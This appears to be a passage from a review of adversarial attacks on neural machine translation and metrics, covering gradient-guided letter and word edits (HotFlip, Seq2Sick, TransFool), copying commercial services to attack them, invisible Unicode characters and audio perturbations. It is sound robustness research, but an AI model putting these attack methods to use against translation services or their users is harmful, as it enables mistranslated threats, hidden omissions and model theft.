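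Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, tested something closer to ordinary noise. They gave COMET and MetricX automatic transcripts of speech, including recognition errors, and compared the scores with those from manual transcripts. The automatic transcripts were effective substitutes, and worked better than translating the reference back into the source language when fewer than 20% of the words were wrong. The 20% threshold applies only to the comparison between these two substitutes and is not a general limit on how much noise the metrics tolerate.

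Errors in the translation itself are a bigger concern. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) searched for small edits to German-to-English translations that sharply lowered the scores from BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET. BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words. One edit, which changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole", lowered COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by about 1.

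Like Michel and colleagues, they had to determine whether a score fell after an edit because the metric was wrong or because the edit changed the meaning. They used human ratings of 2,800 edited translations and their originals to decide. In 25 of 36 combinations of metric, attack and test year, the metric's penalty was significantly larger than the raters'. Character-level attacks succeeded on no more than 18% of translations, whereas one word-level attack succeeded against BERTScore and BLEURT more than 98% of the time. Misspellings in an output are therefore less likely to distort these scores than changed words are.

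Some metrics also penalize minor errors more than severe ones. *DEMETR* (2022), a test of 14 metrics, found that COMET-QE, a version of COMET that uses no reference, was more sensitive to misspelled or repeated words than to a completely unrelated translation. A robustness study that used COMET-QE could therefore overstate the harm from a copied typo and understate the harm from a fluent but unrelated translation.

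References can also contain errors. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) damaged references in seven ways and rescored the same translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Adding typos to 30% of a reference lowered XCOMET's score by 0.21 on average. Rankings of nine systems changed much less, with at most two of the 36 pairs changing order. Replacing the reference with one in another language worsened MetricX's score by only 0.8 points, compared with 7.1 for an unrelated sentence in the right language. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the same weakness applies to outputs. If it does, a learned metric could penalize a translation into the wrong language only slightly.

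In their most dramatic result, swapping the names in a reference raised chrF in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points. This is harder to interpret because a swapped name should remove matching characters, not add them. GPT-5.5, which wrote the altered references, may have changed more than the names. XCOMET and MetricX scored the altered reference higher in about a quarter of cases.

On text from social media, automatic metrics can give higher scores to worse translations. In *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026), human ratings fell from 2.33 for error-free translations to 0.29 for those with the most severe errors, while XCOMET's scores rose by 31% and BERTScore's by 9%. In 29% of the samples, XCOMET gave a score above 0.7 to a translation that people rated 1 or lower. The paper attributes this mainly to mistranslated cultural references, so it is not evidence about typos.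 Still, a high XCOMET score on informal posts is weak evidence of a good translation unless people have checked some of the outputs.

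## How does an attacker who can see inside the model choose what to change?

The attacks that Michel and colleagues compared all rely on a method for estimating how much harm each possible edit would do without trying the edits one by one. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) devised this method in *HotFlip* for a program that sorts news articles by topic. Ebrahimi and colleagues extended it to translation in 2018, partly because of an accident the year before. Facebook's translation system had translated a word as if it were another that differs by one character, turning an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The researchers wanted to search deliberately for edits that cause such errors.

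They built their translation models on the same basic design as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN and trained them on TED talks in the same three languages, French, German and Czech.

### Turning a letter change into a number

In the simplest attack, the attacker changes the input x to increase the loss J(x, y), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct translation y. The loss rises as the correct translation becomes less probable.

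The model first represents each letter as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the letter. In an alphabet of only a, g, t and u, "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "u" is (0, 0, 0, 1). Changing "u" to "a", which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, means adding (1, 0, 0, −1) to the vector for "u".

One forward run of the model gives the loss. One backward run gives the gradient, which contains a derivative for every letter of the alphabet at every position in the sentence. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry of the one-hot vector grew slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the flip vector gives a first-order estimate of the flip's effect:

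estimated change in J = ∂J/∂x(new letter) − ∂J/∂x(old letter)

Both derivatives are for the position of the flip. Here is an example for the German word "gut" (good), with invented derivatives:

| Position | Current letter | a | g | t | u | Best flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | g → t, +0.9 |
| 2 | u | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | u → a, +0.2 |
| 3 | t | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | t → g, +0.8 |

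The largest derivative is the 1.2 for "a" in the second position, but that flip has an estimated gain of only 0.2 because the "u" it replaces already has a derivative of 1.0. The flip with the highest estimated gain turns "gut" into "tut", which is German for "does", so a good translation should change. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of "nacht" (night), which one flip turns into "nackt" (naked). To avoid such cases, they allow an edit only if the result is not in the vocabulary. Under this rule, the attack would choose "gug", with an estimated gain of 0.8.

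The same calculation works for other edits. A deletion, for instance, is a series of flips that move each later letter of the word one place to the left.

Using the gradient to rank all 2,500 possible flips in a 100-letter sentence takes one forward and one backward run. Measuring each flip exactly would take 2,500 forward runs.

The estimates are rough, though, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and a flip moves an entry from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked this by flipping the most promising letter in every word of the German test set. The rank correlation between the estimated and true increases in loss was 0.61, and the true increases varied more than the estimates. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing which edits to try, but it predicts poorly how much damage they will do.

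A table in the earlier HotFlip paper suggests why changing a single letter can matter so much. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a news classifier that builds word vectors from letters, as charCNN does, and looked up which words had vectors closest to those of misspelled words. When "talk" became "taln", the nearest words were "tall", "tale", "tales" and "talent". When "local" became "loral", they included "moral" and "coral". The later layers of the network then receive a vector that resembles that of the wrong word.

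### Choosing several edits

Two edits that work well separately may not work well together, so the attacker also needs a way to combine them. Ebrahimi and colleagues use three:

- The one-shot method computes the gradient once and applies the best edit to every word simultaneously. It is fast, but it ignores how the edits affect each other.
- Greedy search applies the single best edit in the whole sentence, recomputes the gradient for the edited sentence, and repeats.
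- Beam search keeps the five most promising edited sentences at each step instead of one. It ranks candidates by the true loss so far plus the estimated effect of the next edit, which worked better than adding up estimates alone, as HotFlip had done.

This beam search looks for edits to the source and is separate from the one a translation system uses to choose its output. In these experiments, the translation model used greedy decoding because ordinary gradients do not account for the alternatives that a decoding beam keeps.

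### Damaging, removing and replacing

An untargeted attack tries only to make the translation worse. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the one-shot method to edit every word, and compared the results with edits of the same kind chosen at random. These are the BLEU scores afterwards:

| Edit to every word | French, by gradient | French, random | German, by gradient | German, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
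| Flip | 4.27 | 6.98 | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insertion | 4.74 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Deletion | 4.99 | 5.86 | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap | 4.87 | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.74 |

The French model scored 37.5 on clean text, although with a slightly different decoding method, so random flips did over 90% as much damage as the most damaging flips found using the gradient. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen using the gradient. The gradient helped most with flips, where the attacker chooses a new letter as well as a position.

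The small difference is weak evidence about the value of gradients. These models fail almost completely when every word contains an error, whatever the errors are, so a cleverer attacker can do little more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and argue that researchers should compare attackers by whether they can achieve a specific goal.

In a controlled attack, the attacker tries to remove a chosen word from the translation, such as a name or a "not". The attacker maximises the loss on that word alone. In one example, changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt" removed "damn" from the English translation.

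An attack that removes the word by reducing the whole translation to gibberish should not count as a success. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore compare each attack with a perfect removal, which is the original translation with UNK in place of the chosen word. They compute the BLEU score of both the attacked translation and the perfect one against the original translation, and count a success if the first score divided by the second is at least α. With a higher α, more of the original translation must survive. The "damn" example has a ratio of 0.52 because much of the rest of the translation changed too.

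The white-box attacker was clearly better at this task over the range of α. It also needed far fewer edits:

| Source language | Characters changed, by gradient | Characters changed, random | Queries, by gradient | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The character counts are averages over attacks that removed the word, regardless of what happened to the rest of the translation. The query counts include failed attempts and are presumably totals for the roughly 1,100 test sentences in each language. The two attackers took about the same time because the white-box attacker also has to run the model backwards and sort the derivatives. The white-box attacker's practical advantage is that it changes two letters instead of seven, which makes its changes much easier to overlook.

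### Why a chosen replacement is harder

In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the word that should appear instead. The method is the same, except that the attacker minimises the loss on the new word. In one German sentence, changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath". The model was already weak before the attack and had translated the same man's job of violin maker as "wizard maker".

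Targeted attacks succeeded much less often than removals. To remove a word, the attacker only needs some other word in the vocabulary to become more probable, and the German model had a vocabulary of about 66,000 English words. A targeted attack has to make one particular word more probable than all the others, and most words are so improbable at a given point in a sentence that no small edit will do this.

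Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore chose targets by rank. The easiest target is the word with the second-highest probability under the model at that point. When the target was the hundredth most likely word, the attack succeeded less than a tenth as often, even though that word still ranks above more than 99% of the vocabulary.

In one example with a hundredth-ranked target, the attack had to replace "competition" with "throwaway" in the translation of a German sentence about war no longer being a competition between states. It changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and the model wrote that war was no longer "a throwaway planet between states". The forced word led to another error because "throwaway" needed a noun after it.

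A human translator could not have recovered "Wettbewerb" from "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" either. The attacker could change up to 20% of the characters in a sentence, which allows about 16 edits here, and it could make them all in one word. The vocabulary rule stops an edit from creating a different word, but it does not keep the original word legible. "Öberdammt" is therefore much better evidence of a fault in the model than "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt".

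### Seq2Sick: searching among whole words

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) replaces whole words instead of letters, and attacks summarisation as well as translation. The attack adds a change δᵢ to the vector xᵢ that represents each source word i inside the model. It adjusts all the changes together to minimise the sum of a loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, and a penalty for changing too much.

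The losses use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every word in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. Let zₜ(y) be the logit of word y at output position t.

**The non-overlap attack** tries to change the word at every position of the output. If sₜ is the word originally at position t, the loss is

L = Σₜ max{ −ε, zₜ(sₜ) − max zₜ(y) }, with the inner maximum over all words y other than sₜ.

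If the original word has a logit of 7 and the highest-scoring alternative has 4, that position adds 3 to the loss. The attack can reduce the loss by raising the alternative's logit or lowering the original's. Once the alternative leads by the margin ε, the position adds −ε and widening the gap does not reduce the loss further, so the attack shifts to other positions.

Cheng and colleagues describe a successful output as having no words in common with the original, but the formula compares words only at the same position. An output that gained one word at the front and otherwise stayed the same could therefore count as successful.

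**The keyword attack** tries to make every word in a chosen set K appear somewhere in the output:

L = Σₖ minₜ max{ −ε, max zₜ(y) − zₜ(k) }, where the sum is over the keywords k and the inner maximum is over all words y other than k.

The minimum over t lets each keyword go wherever it is easiest to insert, so two keywords can collide at the same position. If "police" and "arrest" both fit best at position 2, one may never appear. Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask, which sets the loss at a position to infinity once a keyword has the highest logit there. This excludes the position from the minimum, so the remaining keywords must go elsewhere.

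### Getting back to real words

The optimisation can move a vector anywhere, but an attacker can only type real words, and almost no points in the space correspond to one. Cheng and colleagues tried the obvious approach of finding the best vectors first and then replacing each with the nearest real word. In the keyword attack, this failed on all 100 texts because the nearest word was often far from the vector the optimisation had found.

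Seq2Sick instead projects after every gradient step, moving each vector to the closest one that belongs to a real word, and computes the next gradient from there. It also penalizes distance to the nearest word, which makes the search less likely to enter regions with few words.

The attacker also needs to keep most of the sentence unchanged. A standard penalty adds up the squares of the changes, so it is lower for many small changes than for one large change of the same total size. Moving ten words by 0.2 each gives a penalty of 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, while moving one word by 2 gives a penalty of 4. The search would therefore move every word slightly, and projection could turn many of these small moves into different words.

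The group lasso penalty treats the numbers in each word's vector as a unit, or "group". It adds up the lengths of the changes without squaring them, so both options have a penalty of 2. Each step also shortens every δᵢ by a fixed amount, or sets it to exactly zero if it is shorter than that. Small changes therefore disappear, and only words that contribute strongly to the attack end up different.

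Put together, the attack minimises

L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σᵢ min ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

subject to every xᵢ + δᵢ being the vector of a real word. Here X stands for all the source vectors, the last minimum is over the vectors w of all real words, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

### Success rates and the number of words changed

Cheng and colleagues attacked recurrent models that take whole words as input. They used 500 English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, for translation into German, and three sets of news texts for summarisation. The summarisation figures below are for Gigaword, whose texts averaged 30.1 words. They chose the keywords at random, leaving out common function words. The last column gives the BLEU score of the changed source against the original, from 0 to 1.

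| Task | Goal | Success | Words changed | Source BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Non-overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 0.349 |
| Translation | One keyword | 100% | 1.8 | 0.705 |
| Translation | Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 0.303 |
| Translation | Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 0.205 |
| Summarisation | Non-overlap | 86.0% | 2.2 | 0.828 |
| Summarisation | One keyword | 99.8% | 2.0 | 0.801 |
| Summarisation | Two keywords | 96.5% | 5.0 | 0.523 |
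| Summarisation | Three keywords | 43.0% | 8.9 | 0.413 |

The high success rates are less alarming given how many words the attacks changed. Inserting three keywords into a translation took an average of 5.3 changes in a sentence of 11.5 words, and an attacker who can rewrite nearly half a sentence can make even an accurate translator produce almost anything. Inserting one keyword required changing about one word in six.

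The 100% success rate with a single keyword did not hold for newer models. Cheng and colleagues report a success rate 17% lower against a Transformer with subwords. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) reran Seq2Sick on 1,000 sentences per language with public Transformer models. It inserted "guerre" (war) into 86.7% of the French translations, but "Krieg" into only 27.4% of the German ones. Their own attack, which uses vectors from the language model GPT-2 to judge which words are similar, reached 99.3% for French and 83.8% for German.

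Sadrizadeh and colleagues also chose target words by rank, and their attack inserted the hundredth most likely word slightly more often than the second, at 85.5% against 76.1% in French. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that success fell steeply for less likely words, probably because they defined success more strictly. They required the rest of the translation to be preserved, while Sadrizadeh and colleagues counted any output that contained the word, at whichever position was easiest. The Sadrizadeh attack also retries with a weaker similarity penalty when it fails.

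### Did the changed sentences keep their meaning?

Cheng and colleagues say that almost all their adversarial examples preserve the meaning of the original. The examples they published mostly suggest otherwise:

| Original source | Changed source | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A child is splashing in the water | A children is unionists in the water | Kinder sind in der Wasser … |
| Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air … | Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air … | Zwei Männer tragen Hund, der in der Luft sitzt … |
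| north korea is entering its fourth winter … | north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter … | north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages |

The first output means "children are in the water", which is about as good a translation as the changed sentence allows. In the second example, the keywords were "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits). Cheng and colleagues say that their attack doesn't simply put the keyword into the source, but here it inserted "dog" and the model translated it correctly. In the third, the keywords were "police" and "arrest", and the source now contains "detectives" and "apprehended", so the summary reflects the changed text.

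A few of the other examples are more convincing. One text reported that flooding on the Yangtze "remains serious" although water levels had fallen. The attack changed "remains" to "becomes" and "on" to "that", and the summary changed from reporting that floods continued to reporting that flooding "recedes". Those edits damage the grammar, but they don't justify a headline with the opposite meaning.

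The non-overlap test has a further weakness in summarisation, because a text can have several good summaries. In one attack on a report about Slobodan Milosevic, the original summary was that he had ordered the army back to barracks, and the new one was that NATO might not attack Kosovo. The original text contained both points.

As evidence that the changes preserved meaning, Cheng and colleagues ran 500 texts from the summarisation task through a commercial sentiment classifier, a program that labels the feeling a text expresses. The label changed in only 2.2% of cases. This is weak evidence because a sentiment label discards nearly everything a sentence says. Replacing "North Korea" with "South Korea", for example, would make a report false without affecting its tone. The test can't detect a change in who did what, which is what a keyword attack alters.

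Human judges can also be too lenient if researchers ask them whether two sentences are "similar". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may say yes when the sentences differ by only a few words, even if the meaning is different. It recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In one of the news sets, it rose from 102 to 114 after non-overlap attacks, 160 after one-keyword attacks and 352 after two-keyword attacks. They conclude that the examples keep their original sentence structure, but this is hard to reconcile with perplexity more than tripling.

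Altered text can have low perplexity and still be less grammatical than the original. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, used gradient-ranked replacements and beam search to write harder test sentences for translation systems. The gradients came from a model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate. In one version, they then edited the results to lower their perplexity. The final texts had about the same perplexity as the originals (68.5 against 69.3), but human ratings of their grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5.

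Their method is not designed to preserve meaning. It turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into one about an odd old man insulting someone called Marta at the market. This is acceptable for their purpose because they judge each translation against the altered sentence, not against a reference translation of the original. Even current models translated the altered texts less well, with XCOMET scores falling by 0.13 for NLLB-200, 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 for TranslateGemma. Some of that fall may reflect how odd the sentences are.

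### A stricter test

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often successful keyword attacks had put the keyword's meaning into the source. They ran Seq2Sick against an English-to-Chinese Transformer on 1,418 news sentences, with one keyword each, and it succeeded on 59.2% of them. In 44.2% of those successes, the attack had added an English word that a bilingual dictionary lists as a translation of the keyword. For example, an attack might insert "sleeping", and the Chinese word for sleeping would then be counted as an error. Without these cases, the success rate is about 33%.

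Attacks that remove a word from the translation have the reverse problem, since the attacker can just delete the corresponding source word. In the three removal attacks that Wu and colleagues tested, 61% to 68% of the successes were invalid for this reason. The problem is milder for Ebrahimi and colleagues' letter edits, because a reader can usually still recognise a misspelled word.

Wu and colleagues propose a stricter rule. The attacker picks a source word that the model translates correctly, must leave that word alone, and may change only the words around it. The attack succeeds if none of the dictionary translations of the chosen word appear in the output. These are the results for the Transformer:

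| Attack | Success | Share of tokens edited |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 10.6% | 32.1% |
| Seq2Sick, with its goal reversed | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' attack | 72.9% | 12.2% |

Wu and colleagues' attack uses gradients to learn a probability for every possible replacement, and penalises sentences to which two language models assign low probability. As in the experiment on removing words by changing letters, gradients helped a lot when the attacker had a specific goal. Random replacement edited more than twice as many tokens and succeeded about a seventh as often.

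The rule also requires a fluent and meaningful source, and the attacks met that condition less well. On 100 sentences where every gradient-guided attack had succeeded, human raters judged 34% of the sources from Wu and colleagues' attack to be meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. For Seq2Sick, the figures were 21%, 63% and 16%. When the surrounding sentence barely makes sense, the right translation of an untouched word may become unclear, so 72.9% probably still overstates how often the model was at fault.

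## Can deployed and pretrained translation systems be attacked?

Companies such as Google keep their models' parameters private, so an attacker cannot compute the gradients needed to rank edits. However, the attacker can train a close copy of the model on the translations that the service returns, and compute gradients on the copy.

### Copying a commercial system

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied three services: Google, Bing and Systran. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to each, collected the German translations and trained a Transformer on the pairs. They estimate that the data could cost as little as $10. These are the BLEU scores of the services and their copies:

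| Test | System | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Service | 32.0 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| News | Copy | 31.5 | 32.4 | 27.6 |
| TED talks | Service | 32.0 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| TED talks | Copy | 31.1 | 32.0 | 31.4 |

An attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the service, and two systems with similar scores can make different mistakes. Wallace and colleagues therefore also scored each copy's output against the service's output, which gave between 65.6 and 69.0 BLEU. For comparison, two small German-to-English Transformers that they trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other.

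An attacker can copy a translation system without knowing much about it. In the researchers' trials on their own models, a copy with a different architecture, trained on parliamentary debates instead of TED talks, came within 0.8 BLEU of the original, though it needed three times as much data.

### From the copy to the original

The attack uses the copy's gradients to choose replacements for tokens in the source. Because gradient estimates are rough, it tries the 50 most promising replacements at each position and keeps the one that works best on the copy. The attacker then submits the altered sentence to the real service.

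In a targeted flip, the attacker tries to replace one word of the translation with its opposite. Wallace and colleagues barred the attack from putting the opposite word or its synonyms into the source, the most obvious way to cheat. In a separate example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google translate the temperature as "22°C", or about 72°F, which is 30 degrees below the edited temperature.

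They also produced what they call malicious nonsense, which looks like gibberish but translates into a threat or an insult. They tested both attacks on 200 sentences:

| Service | Flips that worked on the copy | Of these, worked on the service | Nonsense that worked on the copy | Of these, worked on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
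| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Multiplying the two rates for flips gives an overall success rate of about 10% for Bing and 19% for Google. These rates are poor for an attacker who needs one particular sentence mistranslated, but good enough for one who can choose among many. Attacks designed on an ordinary Transformer, trained on public data instead of Google's output, worked on Google 8.8% of the time. Copying the service roughly doubled the success rate, but some attacks worked without it, so separately trained systems evidently share some weaknesses.

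The flips changed 10% to 13% of the tokens, and Wallace and colleagues did not measure how well the source kept its meaning. The nonsense attack is also hard to interpret. It starts with a threatening sentence and garbles it for as long as the translation stays the same. In one published example, the words for bombing and land are still recognisable, so a tolerant human reader might also translate the garbled sentence as a threat.

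Two further attacks are better evidence of a fault, because they leave the original sentence intact and add a phrase that works on almost any input. When one German word was added seven times to English sentences, Systran's translations scored 5.5 BLEU against its translations of the original sentences, compared with about 60 when seven random tokens were added. Another phrase made Bing omit the phrase itself and everything after it in 76 of 100 tests. Someone who saw only the German would have no sign that text was missing.

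These attacks worked in April 2020, and Wallace and colleagues reported them to the three companies. They did not compare models of different sizes.

### What a defence cost

Wallace and colleagues also propose a way to make a translation system harder to copy. For each request, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those too different from its best one. It then works out how training on each remaining candidate would change a model, and returns the one that would misdirect the training most.

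In a simulation, this defense lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the service's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. The service lost almost half as much quality as the copy and needed far more computation for every request. At the strongest setting, the share of nonsense attacks that transferred fell from 38% to 27%. It was unlikely to reach zero, since 11.5% transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. The lost quality and extra computation are hard to justify for a company that sells translation, because the defense stops only a minority of attacks.

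### Fluent edits against a pretrained model

Seq2Sick often produced broken English, partly because it used the translation model's own vectors to judge which words were similar. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, take the vectors from a language model instead and add a term for fluency. Their attack looks for a changed sentence that minimises

L_Adv + α L_Sim + β L_LM

- L_Adv is the average log-probability of each token in the correct translation, given the correct tokens before it. Minimising it makes the correct translation less probable.
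- L_Sim is the average cosine distance between the old and new token at each position. It is zero wherever the token is unchanged, so it favours a few replacements by related words.
- L_LM is the average negative log-probability that a language model with the design of GPT-2 gives to each token of the changed sentence. It is high for ungrammatical text.

The weights α and β are 20 and 1.8. The search projects back to real tokens after every gradient step, as Seq2Sick does. It stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, and an attack counts as successful if the score falls below 50%. When the researchers used the translation model's vectors instead, the success rate hardly changed, but the similarity of the sources fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

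The attacks targeted Marian models, each of which translates a single language pair, and mBART50, a pretrained multilingual model. Source similarity here is the cosine similarity of two sentence vectors, and identical sentences score 1.

| English into | Marian: success | Marian: source similarity | mBART50: success | mBART50: source similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 69.4% | 0.85 | 60.7% | 0.84 |
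| German | 69.5% | 0.84 | 62.9% | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 73.8% | 0.88 | 57.5% | 0.90 |

Michel and colleagues' nearest-neighbour attack and a version of Seq2Sick both succeeded on fewer than 40% of sentences.

The pretrained model appears somewhat harder to attack, but this may be due more to the attack's search method than to the model. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also ran a black-box version, which chose edits with Marian's gradients and queried mBART50 only to decide when to stop. It succeeded against mBART50 on 70%, 67% and 63% of sentences, more than the attack that used mBART50's own gradients, so many sentences that had survived the first attack could still be attacked. It also changed more tokens, about 16% instead of 10%, which could explain part of the difference. Marian and mBART50 differ in size, training data and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of them.

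### How much of the damage was the model's fault?

One of TransFool's edits changed "Oregon" to "Quebec" in a sentence that began "The most eager is Oregon". Marian's French translation correctly named Quebec but left out "the most eager is". Both differences lower the score against the original reference translation, although only the omission is an error. A high similarity score does not rule out such a change in meaning, because "Oregon" and "Quebec" have similar vectors.

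The formula that fitted Belinkov and Bisk's results gives a rough estimate of the problem's size. In French, the attack changed 14% of the tokens. If each changed token correctly changed one word of the translation, a perfect translator's BLEU score against the old reference would be multiplied by 0.86^2.5, a loss of about 31%. The measured loss was 57%, so about half of it may not have been due to Marian's translation errors.

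Sadrizadeh and colleagues checked this differently, by translating the French back into English and comparing the result with the sentence Marian had received. The average BLEURT similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the edited ones. The edits made Marian's translations worse, but by less than the success rates suggest.

The same problem affects their finding that edits chosen on an English-to-German model also worked on English-to-French models for about 61% of sentences, because changing a name alters the correct translation in every language.

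### Searching with outputs alone

An attacker who has no suitable model for computing gradients can search by trial and error. WSLS, a word-replacement attack used for comparison in the TransFool paper, succeeded on 40% to 56% of sentences against mBART50. WSLS changed about 30% of the tokens and needed between 1,200 and 1,800 queries per sentence, whereas the black-box version of TransFool needed 23 to 36.

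Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, reduce the number of queries to one per sentence after some preparation. They collect the target system's outputs for 50 texts, sort the texts and outputs into three groups by meaning, and train a small classifier to predict the group. They then replace words with synonyms that push the classifier towards the group furthest in meaning from the text. They hope that a sentence that misleads the classifier will also mislead the translation system.

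With one query, this attack lowered BLEU scores for English-to-French translation by 23% on Google Translate and by about 40% on Alibaba's and Baidu's services. For English to Chinese, the losses were 41% on Google and 57% on the other two. The edited sources had an average similarity of 0.87 to 0.88, as scored by a language model rather than human raters. As with TransFool, some of the loss may not have come from translation errors.

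When Wang and colleagues reran TransFool for comparison, it lowered Google's English-to-Chinese score by 41%. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' black-box tests on sentences from the same collection, mBART50's score fell by 71%. This is some evidence that the commercial system was harder to damage, although the two groups' set-ups differed.

The same study attacked the large language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but as emotion and sentiment classifiers rather than translators. One query changed the label for 32% to 51% of the texts. This result is weak evidence about how well GPT-4o would translate the edited texts, because a synonym can change a borderline text's label from "positive" to "neutral" without making the text harder to translate. The study did not compare translation models of different sizes.

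### Characters a reader cannot see

The edits described so far are visible to anyone who reads the source text carefully, but *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) used invisible ones. Computers store text as a sequence of numbers, one for each Unicode character. Different sequences can look the same on screen, but a tokenizer works directly on the numbers.

| Edit | On the screen | In the model's input |
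|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Nothing, since it has no shape or width | An extra symbol, which may split a word |
| Look-alike | The usual letter, such as Cyrillic "а" for Latin "a" | A rare or unknown token |
| Reordering | Normal text, because control characters rearrange it for display | The characters in their stored order |
| Deletion | Nothing, because a backspace erases an added character | The added character and the backspace |

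Google's English-to-Russian system produced the Russian word for "father" when given "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а". In another example, an instruction to send money showed account 1234 on the screen but stored the digits as 4321, and the French translation contained 4321. The model correctly translated the text it received, so the fault is in the surrounding software, which allowed the displayed and stored versions to differ.

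Boucher and colleagues decided where to put the edits using differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with 32 random sets of edits, each written as a list of numbers. For each set, it builds a new one by adding the scaled difference between two other sets to a third. It then keeps either the original or the new set, whichever changes the translation more. Ten rounds require a few hundred translations per sentence.

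Boucher and colleagues attacked a public English-to-French Transformer using 500 sentences, and Google Translate and Microsoft's service using 20 each. Translation quality fell on all three systems, and it fell further as the number of edits rose from one to five. Edits found on one commercial service also worsened translations by the other. The edits did not change the meaning of the source as a person reads it, so these attacks avoid the main objection to word replacement. The study did not test whether larger models were more robust.

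Before translation, a program can use fixed rules to undo most of these edits, which, unlike spelling errors, follow predictable patterns. This step, called normalisation, can delete invisible characters, carry out the backspaces and put the characters in the order a screen would show them. Deleting invisible characters requires care because Persian spelling, for example, uses one of them. Look-alikes are harder to undo because Unicode had almost 144,000 characters at the time, and a Cyrillic "а" is correct in a Russian word.

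A more general remedy is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character-recognition software. In Boucher and colleagues' test, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered BLEU on ordinary text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread it.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, found that invisible and look-alike characters survived delivery by text message and looked normal on Android phones and iPhones. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that look-alike characters can mislead current large language models on coursework questions. Neither paper tested translation, but both suggest that developers still don't normalise text consistently.

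### Attacking speech translation

A sound recording contains thousands of numbers per second, and an attacker can change each one slightly. Unlike Seq2Sick, an attack on sound does not have to project its changes back to real words, because any list of numbers within the permitted range is a playable sound.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, used this freedom to make systems output a whole chosen sentence, such as "Shame on you." With access to the model's parameters, they add a signal δ to the recording x and adjust it to minimise

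L(δ) = −Σ log P(target token | x + δ, earlier tokens)

The sum covers every token of the target sentence in every language under attack. The parameter ε limits the strength of the signal, and a filter restricts the signal to 1–4 kHz.

They tested Canary and four versions of Seamless, Meta's speech translation system. They ran 60 attacks on each version of Seamless, pairing each of 12 recordings in six languages with each of five target sentences. An attack succeeded if the English output was close enough in meaning to the target.

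| Version of Seamless | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 59 | 52 | 32 |
| Medium | 60 | 57 | 44 |
| M4T v2 | 57 | 54 | 25 |
| Expressive | 55 | 49 | 36 |

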